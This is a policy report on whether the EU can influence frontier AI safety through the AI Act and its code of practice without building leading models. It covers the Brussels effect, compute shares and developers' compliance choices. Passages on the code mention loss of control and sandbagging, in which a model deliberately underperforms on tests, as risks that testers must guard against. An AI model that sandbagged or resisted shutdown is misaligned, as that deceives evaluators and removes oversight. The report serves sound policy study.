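# Whether Europe can shape global AI safety without leading frontier development

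## Europe's position in advanced AI and the question of its influence

The European Union (EU) has 27 member countries and about 450 million inhabitants. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the most detailed binding law anywhere on the most capable AI models. Companies in the United States and China make almost all of those models. Officials, researchers and the companies disagree about how much the EU, or Europe more widely, can influence how developers elsewhere build and release them.

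A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The term is relative, so a model that led the field in 2025 is no longer a frontier model in late 2026. The AI Act uses a wider term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The frontier models discussed here are all general-purpose models, but most general-purpose models are much less capable. The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm, and imposes extra duties on their developers.

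### Who acts for the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels, proposes laws, enforces some of them directly and negotiates trade agreements. Its president is Ursula von der Leyen. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt the Commission's proposals. Member states keep control of defence, intelligence and most public money.

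These bodies often disagree. During the negotiations on the AI Act, Parliament sought to ban most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A coalition of member states led by France obtained looser terms, including an exemption for national security (Csernatoni, 2025, *The EU's AI Power Play*). The Act therefore does not cover a government's use of a powerful model for national security.

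The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties apply in stages, and a 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified and delayed parts of the Act.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents and answers from developers. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 code of practice, whose safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk.

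National authorities supervise most other AI systems. In November 2026, sixteen member states had still not formally named theirs, more than a year after the deadline, according to *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (陈, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by Politico.

Britain is in Europe but left the EU in 2020. It has no vote on EU law, and the AI Act binds British companies, like American ones, only when they do business in the EU. Britain still matters here because London is home to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, mostly by agreement with their developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, found that Britain committed more public money to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 than any EU country, with $1.6 billion of the roughly $3.7 billion committed by European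 governments. Figures for "Europe" often include Britain and Norway, which makes the EU look stronger than it is.

### How far European models trail

American companies make the leading models of late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single index. When it published the current version in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has since taken first place with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The strongest European model, Mistral Large 4 from the Paris company Mistral, scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it ranked as the best model from outside the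 United States and China.

The table compares selected models on this index. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Model | Developer | Country | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | closed | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States | closed | 50 |
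| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | open-weight | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | closed | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | open-weight | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | open-weight | 26 |

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, outscores Mistral's flagship by ten points on the composite score, but the composite hides some variation. Mistral Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.3 on a separate index of coding agents, and Mistral places it among the top five models for cybersecurity. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out that the cybersecurity result is partly due to several leading closed models refusing one of the tasks and so scoring near zero on it.

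The gap can also be measured in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the score of each leading open-weight model. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but its model scores so far below Kimi that it almost certainly trails by more than three months. A year earlier, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, estimated that European companies were six to twelve months behind. All these figures compare only public models. Developers may have stronger ones in-house, in which case the true gap is longer.

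Europe's lag dates back to at least 2023. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since then has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. A model's nationality is sometimes debatable, though. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind, and therefore the leading model Gemini 3 Pro, under the United Kingdom. The laboratory is based in London but has an American owner. Counting it as British would put Europe, though not the EU, at the frontier in late 2025.

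### Computing power and money

Developers train and run these models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, a resource called compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe's future, puts Europe's current share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. Negele and colleagues also give 5 per cent.

The estimate is rough. The forecast is for Europe to have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, against a world total of about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year. If that total is growing at the forecast's rate of about 2.2 times a year, 2 gigawatts would be nearer 3 per cent of it by December. On the other hand, the underlying list of European sites leaves out general-purpose data centres, some of which also run AI. The list also includes Britain and Norway, so the EU's share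 is lower than Europe's.

Compute alone does not explain why European models trail. China holds about 11 per cent of the world's compute measured by electrical power, but its chips do less work per watt, and Europe 2031 puts its share at about 5 per cent by equivalent chip performance. That is close to Europe's share, yet Chinese developers are far ahead of Mistral. Part of the reason is probably that China's compute is more concentrated. Until recently, a developer had to gather the chips for a large training run at one site, and Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) describes Europe's stock as small and scattered, with too little power at any single site and member states that struggle to coordinate.

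Andersson Lipcsey and Negele regard a lack of capital as the main cause of the gap. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and about $21 billion into European AI, according to Stanford data cited by 陈. Csernatoni notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds 2 per cent. An American company may therefore well control a data centre located in Europe.

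Europeans disagree about whether to try to close the gap. In October 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the idea of leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that von der Leyen thinks the gains lie in using frontier AI rather than building it. A month later the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Frontier developers take years to build, so for some time at least, Europe will have to influence companies based elsewhere if it is to shape the strongest models.

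### What counts as safety, and as influence

In this report, "AI safety" covers only three kinds of risk. The first is large-scale misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into many computer networks. The second is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The third is serious accidents, in which a model fails in a setting such as a power grid or a hospital without anyone intending harm. The EU also regulates AI to protect privacy, copyright and equal treatment, and those aims take up much of the AI Act. This report discusses them only where they affect frontier models.

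The harms do not all come from the frontier. Mistral has reported some misuse of Large 4 for cyberattacks in live traffic, as Maier notes. But new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, and so European influence over safety is mostly a matter of influence over the companies that make them. Such influence can take four forms, which serve as tests in what follows:

- Changing what developers do. A frontier developer trains, tests, secures or releases a model differently because of a European rule or request. Something the company would have done anyway does not count, although outsiders often cannot tell.
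- Finding out what developers are doing. European officials learn what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what has gone wrong with it. They learn this from more than the company's public statements, and early enough to act.
- Stopping a dangerous model. European authorities can prevent a release or reverse it. Keeping a model out of the EU is a weaker power than preventing its release elsewhere, or its use inside the company that made it.
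- Shaping the rules of others. Governments outside the EU adopt laws or standards that they would not have adopted without Europe's example or its bargaining.

Success on one test of influence is poor evidence of success on another. A developer might rewrite its safety policy to satisfy EU regulators but keep its strongest model in-house, where no European official can examine it. A foreign parliament might copy the AI Act's wording without giving anyone the power to enforce it. Developers also do not always control who can use their models. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its most capable models.

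### Two opposing theses

One view is that Europe can shape frontier AI through its rules without building frontier models. Companies want access to its large and wealthy market, and they often find it cheaper to run one set of procedures worldwide than to keep a separate one for Europe. A European rule can thus become global practice, and other governments may copy it, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In OMFIF's *Europe's AI moment*, Andrea Correa argues that this law shaped corporate behaviour far outside its formal reach, and that credible leadership on AI governance would give Europe similar leverage. Supporters can also point to the code of practice. *AI Preparedness*, a set of proposals from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among its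 signatories and recommends promoting the code as a global safety baseline. On this view, Europe's place outside the contest between Washington and Beijing may even be useful, because rivals that distrust each other need a third party to check that both keep an agreement. CFG suggests that Europe could supply tools for this, such as systems that track AI chips and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

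On the opposing view, a rule-maker without frontier developers loses influence as capabilities advance. Foreign companies follow European rules because they want European customers, and that motive weakens if Europe's share of the world economy shrinks. CFG itself ties regulatory leverage to economic scale. Meanwhile, Europe is becoming more dependent on foreign AI. Once European hospitals, factories and ministries rely on a foreign model, a regulator that excludes its maker does damage at home. Mensch argues that the owner of a closed model controls its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Negele and colleagues find that Europe's main strategic levers give it only limited influence. They warn that on present trends the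 EU and its member states may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI systems and economic and strategic marginalisation.

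## Why developers outside Europe might follow European rules everywhere

The Brussels effect is the main reason to think that Europe can influence frontier AI through rules alone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the effect, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or other governments' cooperation. Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which foreign governments adopt EU-style laws, sometimes after lobbying by companies that already comply.

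The de facto effect requires no treaty or foreign legislation, so it would be Europe's most direct way of changing what American developers do. It depends on whether following European rules everywhere is profitable, so it can be checked against an AI company's costs and revenues.

### Bradford's five conditions

EU rules spread through the market only if five conditions hold together. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, describes them roughly as follows:

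- The market is large and fairly uniform, so that few global companies can afford to give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- The political will exists to make the rules strict. Where two jurisdictions differ, a company that wants a single standard has to choose the stricter one.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Capital can leave for a country with looser rules, but consumers stay where they live.
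- Companies cannot cheaply split their products or conduct by region, a property that Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Non-divisibility, the difficulty of following different rules in different markets, explains why companies apply some EU rules worldwide and not others. The difficulty can be legal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for all. It can be technical, as when engineers cannot separate European users' data from everyone else's. Running two production lines may also cost more than a company would save by following looser rules elsewhere. And a company may not want to tell its other customers that it protects them less well than Europeans.

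In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) were the first to apply this theory fully to AI. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which contained no duties for general-purpose models, and published three months before ChatGPT was released. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to have a de facto effect. They thought this was likely in some cases for foundation models (an older term for much the same thing as general-purpose models), but much depended on whether the final law would cover such models directly, which it does.

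### How well frontier models fit the conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. Europe accounted for about 20 per cent of AI spending in 2021, the Commission had assumed 22 per cent based on software sales, and the EU produced about 15 per cent of world output. The spending figure includes Norway and Switzerland, and all three figures predate the boom in language models. They also describe the whole market, so they only approximate the number that matters here, the European share of a frontier developer's own revenue. A company that sells mainly to American software firms could earn well under 15 per cent of its revenue in Europe.

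Even a large market's rules don't spread abroad if the companies selling there are local. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast chemicals, where global companies followed EU rules abroad, with metals, where the rules did not spread because most producers sold within one region. Frontier AI resembles chemicals, since a handful of American companies sell the same models around the world. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to have little effect on Chinese developers because few sold outside China. Several now release open-weight models worldwide, but a company that gives its model away has less European revenue to protect.

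Regulatory capacity was more doubtful in 2022. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung considered close to impossible. They also cited a poor precedent in privacy law: in 2021, Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises several American technology companies, had left 98 per cent of the major cases referred to it unresolved. The final Act avoids that bottleneck for general-purpose models by giving supervision almost exclusively to the AI Office, as Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

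EU rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere on at least one point. For frontier models, the comparison should include what developers already do voluntarily. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that some widely sold models already met many of the draft's requirements for high-risk uses. Where a developer already meets a requirement, it can comply worldwide without changing anything, and the EU has gained no influence over its conduct.

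The condition that the target of regulation cannot move away is only partly met. Bradford's argument concerns consumers, but frontier developers earn much of their money from businesses. The investment research company Sacra reports in its profile *Anthropic* that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. A multinational could shift AI-heavy work to an office outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung think such moves would usually cost too much, and the draft Act covered systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. European customers also have few alternatives. Mistral's best model scores less than half as high as Anthropic's, so many buyers would probably accept a somewhat higher price before switching.

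A developer that is short of chips would lose less by leaving Europe, because it could use the chips that had served Europeans to serve Americans instead. Developers may actually face such shortages. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, which suggests that demand was growing faster than its supply.

Whether frontier models are divisible depends on the stage at which a developer has to make the European version different, which Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A change to the training data or method is an early fork and may require a second model. Training one is much more expensive than it used to be. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, whereas Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.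 The later figure includes the cost of serving customers, but a second frontier model for Europe would almost certainly be a major expense.

A separate European version costs far less when a company can make it by modifying a finished product. For example, Tesla reduced the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. AI developers can do the same with filters, instructions and access rules added after training. Anthropic already sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards for different customers. A developer that can do this can probably also adjust safeguards by country.

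### Whether to stay in Europe

When the EU adopts a new rule, a developer must decide whether to keep selling there and whether to offer one version of its model or two. It stays if its European profit exceeds the cost of compliance. This profit is revenue minus the costs that rise with sales, mainly computing to serve customers. Training costs do not count, because the developer pays them with or without Europe. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it would still be worse off without European customers as long as they pay more than it costs to serve them. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, which makes any large market hard to give up.

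A hypothetical developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, 15 per cent of it from the EU. (For scale, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.) If 40 cents of each dollar remain after the costs that rise with sales, Europe contributes $2.4 billion a year. If compliance costs $100 million, the developer stays in the EU market. It would stay even if it expected to pay the maximum fine every year, which Crum gives as 3 per cent of annual turnover, or $1.2 billion in this case.

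Staying in Europe becomes less worthwhile for a developer if the EU's share of its sales falls. On the same assumptions, the maximum fine equals a year's European profit when that share is 7.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, annual European profit is only $800 million, and a developer that expected repeated fines would do better to leave.

Ordinary compliance costs are unlikely to have that result. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the Commission that put the cost of a new quality management system (a company's internal procedures for meeting the rules) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. That estimate was for high-risk systems, and the duties for frontier AI surely cost more. But even a hundred times as much would be a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Large costs are more likely to come from legal uncertainty, delay, or a rule that makes the product worse.

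### One version or two

A developer that stays compares its profit outside the EU under two arrangements. Siegmann and Anderljung express the comparison as an inequality. In simplified form, the developer sells the EU version everywhere if:

revenue outside the EU from the EU version − running cost of EU compliance there

is greater than

revenue outside the EU from a separate version − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of maintaining two versions

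The inequality omits the fixed cost of EU compliance because the developer has already paid it to stay in the European market. It also assumes that a model that complies with EU law meets every other country's rules. If another government's rules conflicted with the EU's, the developer would need two versions regardless of cost.

In practice, a developer decides at the same time whether to sell in Europe and whether to make a separate European version. A separate version might be too expensive to be worthwhile, while a single compliant version sold worldwide is still profitable. The developer leaves Europe only if the cheaper of these options costs more than it earns there.

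The table continues the example. The invented developer sells $34 billion a year outside the EU and keeps 40 per cent of any sale as profit. All figures are illustrative.

| EU duty | Assumed effect outside the EU | Cost of applying it worldwide | Cost of limiting it to the EU | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous capabilities | none | $0 | $10 million | worldwide |
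| Meet stricter standards for all training data | 0.5% of sales lost | $68 million | $500 million | worldwide |
| Stop training on customers' conversations | 1% of sales lost | $136 million | $5 million | EU only |
| Remove a popular feature | 3% of sales lost | $408 million | $5 million | EU only |
| Have staff review a share of all use | costs 1% of revenue | $340 million | $20 million | EU only |

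A developer has to test each model only once for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The same model answers users in Madrid and Chicago, so a test for the European release also covers the American one, and keeping an untested version for other markets would save nothing. The developer can also reuse documentation across markets with almost no extra work. Protection against theft is even harder to confine to Europe, because a thief who copies the model's parameters from an American server has the whole model.

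Limits on features or on the use of data are easier to confine to Europe. The developer can switch off a feature for European accounts or leave European customers' conversations out of its training data. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that identifying customers in the EU will be cheap if regulators accept a reasonable effort, such as checking the user's IP address. Developers also tend to follow rules only in Europe when those rules require staff in proportion to use. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation, for which Facebook used between 15,000 and 35,000 people, according to one 2021 estimate.

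The effects of rules on training data are less predictable. A quality standard for the whole dataset is expensive to meet twice, which favours a single version. But a rule that models for Europe must learn mainly from European data would force developers to make a separate version for Europe. In the example, the developer would pay for a second model once the stricter data standard cost it about 3.7 per cent of its sales outside the EU.

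Growth outside Europe also favours making a separate European version. Lost sales increase with the size of the market, while the cost of a second version is mostly fixed. If the invented developer's sales outside the EU grew tenfold, the stricter data standard would cost it $680 million worldwide, and a separate European model would be cheaper unless training costs had also risen. Growth on that scale is possible. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current monthly sales projected over a year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026.

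European testing rules may not make models safer outside Europe, because developers can limit some fixes to the European market. Suppose an EU-mandated test shows that a model can plan cyberattacks. If the developer changes the training, everyone gets the safer model. If it adds a filter instead, it can apply the filter only in Europe, leaving users elsewhere without that protection even though their model was tested.

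Two other pressures favour fixing a fault worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company that has found a fault in Europe may struggle to convince an American court that it did not know about the same fault in its American products. They add that companies might instead separate their products and risk teams so that European findings do not count elsewhere, but a developer can hardly do this when its products share one underlying model. The small number of frontier developers may also help, because if they all adopt a costly safeguard worldwide, none of them loses customers to the others. Google and Facebook did something similar when they applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

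Developers will reuse their European paperwork elsewhere only if other regulators can use it. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team preparing its first report on a model's risks under the code of practice. The team can write the report for the AI Office alone or in a form that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra can also interpret. Christoph argues that a common template, listing the version tested and the testers' access and methods, would make the shared report cheaper. Without one, the team might have to prepare five different packages. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Those that hope to build their own industry may prefer a national system even at a higher cost.

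### Delayed and withheld releases

Developers can also stagger their releases by region. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch elsewhere first and take on the cost of EU compliance later. The delay gives Europeans some protection from a new model's early faults, but the rest of the world gets the model without waiting for it to meet European requirements.

Meta went further in July 2024, when it announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reported. Multimodal models handle images, audio or video as well as text. Axios' *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU* described the decision as part of a growing willingness among American technology companies to withhold products from Europe.

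Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4. Its licence withholds the rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. Meta says in its published guidance that companies based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU, and that the same terms apply to Llama 3.2 and 3.3. An American company could therefore sell customers in Germany a service built on Llama 4 that a German company had no right to build.

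Sources disagree about why Meta withheld some models from the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* attributes the original decision to privacy law, because EU data regulators had suggested that Meta might be breaking the law by training on its users' data. Meta kept its text-only Llama 3.1 available in the EU, which fits a dispute about particular data better than a general objection to AI regulation. ioplus' *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* infers that the AI Act was the reason. The privacy explanation is better supported for 2024, but both laws may have contributed by the time of Llama 4.

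The episode is partly consistent with the theory. Meta let others download the Llama models under an open licence, so it had little direct European revenue to lose by withdrawing. A company that sells access to a closed model would lose much more. But a company can also withdraw only partially. Meta withdrew its models from European developers but still allowed them to reach European consumers through foreign companies. This mainly hurt Europe's own AI industry, and the licence contains no sign that Meta changed the models for anyone else.

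### Learning instead of market force

Crum doubts that the AI Act will spread mainly through market force. The alternative is experimentalist governance, a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for problems that many governments share and none knows how to solve. Each government tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and copies what seems to work. The EU is then one of several sources of ideas and changes its own rules in response to others. The rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum places experimentalist governance and the Brussels effect on a spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the end where everyone accepts the EU as the rule-setter.

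The EU's privacy law spread through a few large internet platforms, which are hard to divide by region and hard for users to leave. Crum argues that AI products work more like plug-ins, because customers can replace one model with another and providers can adapt their products to each country, as many smartphone app makers already do. Crum therefore expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms.

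Crum's objection is right about switching. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. The prediction of a fragmented market has been less accurate at the frontier, where a few companies lead. Even when a product can be varied by market, the model underneath may not be. A carmaker can adapt its voice assistant for France, but the assistant is likely to run on a model that the developer tested once for the whole world. Crum's objection is therefore stronger against the Act's rules for particular uses of AI than against its duties for frontier models.

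Crum also thinks other governments are unlikely to copy the Act whole, because much of it prescribes procedures, such as assessing and documenting risks, and leaves the detailed standards for later. It also mixes national and central supervision. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst likewise find the Act poorly designed for export and describe it as hard law built around softer technical standards. These objections mainly concern the de jure effect, since a developer can apply an EU testing procedure worldwide even if no other country adopts any of the Act.

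The two theories make different predictions about where safety practices come from. If market force explains them, developers should change their conduct when EU duties begin to apply, even in countries that have no such rules. Mutual learning predicts that EU rules should also draw on ideas from elsewhere. The code of practice is a likely example, because AI companies and outside experts helped write it and brought experience from other markets. To the extent that the code records what frontier developers were already doing, their worldwide compliance with it is a sign of their influence on Europe.

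## What the AI Act and its code of practice require of the most capable models

The AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in a few pages and leaves most of the detail on how to meet them to the code of practice. If an American company trains a new frontier model in early 2027 and wants to sell it in Europe, Articles 51 to 56 of the Act apply to it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Digital Omnibus left the developer's duties in these articles unchanged and changed only the legal standing of codes of practice.

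### From the training run to the European market

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to judge before training ends, the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

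This threshold is low by the standards of late 2026. The 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would cross it in about two months if each sustained 500 trillion operations a second. The presumption therefore probably covers models well behind the frontier.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In advice on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

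The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers budget their computing power in advance, so they should normally give notice before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

Many of the other duties begin when the company places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Before that, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

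Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. The company must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also inform businesses that build on the model about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform businesses, unless they pose systemic risk.

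Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

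These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

### The legal weight of the code

Article 55 does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is acceptable, but the code supplies much of that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

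Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing gives them limited protection. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the law does not presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. The law does presume compliance when a developer follows a harmonised standard, a technical norm written by European standards bodies, but only to the extent the standard covers the developer's duties.

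The Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) gives this "limited legal effect" as the reason for amending Article 56. Previously the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. It has now lost that power, which was one possible way to hold non-signatories to the same standard. It could still write binding common rules if the AI Office found the code inadequate, but the Commission has already confirmed that the code is adequate.

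### The company's framework and the four compulsory risks

The safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) published in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. The company starts by writing a framework, a standing policy for all its models with systemic risk. The framework has to include:

- the points in development at which the company will run quick checks, set for example by the amount of training compute
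- the levels of risk it recognises, and the safeguards it would need at each level
- an estimate of when it will build a model that passes the highest level reached so far
- who in the company is responsible for managing risk
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed.

The company reviews this framework at least once a year. The code also describes one way of assigning responsibility for risk that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. Under that arrangement, among other things, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on responsibility in detail and adds a checklist.

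Each new model then goes through a full risk assessment before release. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the consequences much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
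- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The company must also consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The company decides which of these risks are systemic for its model. It has to explain its process to the AI Office, but it could conclude that only the four compulsory risks need full analysis.

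### Testing by the company and by outsiders

For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model and works out how harm could happen. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages or just a word such as "moderate".

The code requires testers to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill a realistic attacker would have, and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. Where appropriate, testers get a version with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusal to do a dangerous task doesn't show whether it could do the task. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

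Outside evaluators must also test the model. The company chooses them, but they need relevant expertise and may not depend on it financially or be under its control. One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks, so a model that advances the frontier would rarely qualify.

The other exception is easier to use. It applies if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses this exception only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

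After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Europeans could therefore learn about a model from independent evaluators even if the AI Office has few testers of its own, although the company still sets the criteria for who gets access.

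### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is the code's strongest rule on paper, but each signatory decides for itself what counts as acceptable.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. The code does not set a maximum probability of harm or a score at which development has to stop.

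For example, suppose two developers' models each complete 40 per cent of a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons. One developer set its limit for release at 30 per cent, so it must hold its model back or add safeguards, while the other set its limit at 60 per cent and can release its model. Both have followed the code if they gave adequate reasons for their limits. A developer that fears falling behind a rival can also raise its limit later. It has to record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

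The code's standard also depends partly on the industry itself, because the glossary defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best. But many measures require the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice and can draw on outside research, so scientific progress may raise the standard even if companies are slow to change.

It makes sense to leave the limits open because the science of testing is immature and a fixed score would go out of date along with the test it came from. The AI Office also does not have to accept a developer's reasoning. Article 55 is binding whatever the framework contains, and signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. However, the office would struggle to reject a careless limit without enough expertise to challenge the company's own analysis.

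Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

### Safeguards and security

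The company can choose its safeguards, as long as they can withstand attempts to get round them. The code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers and limiting early access to vetted users. This freedom matters outside Europe because a company that chooses a filter can apply it only to European accounts.

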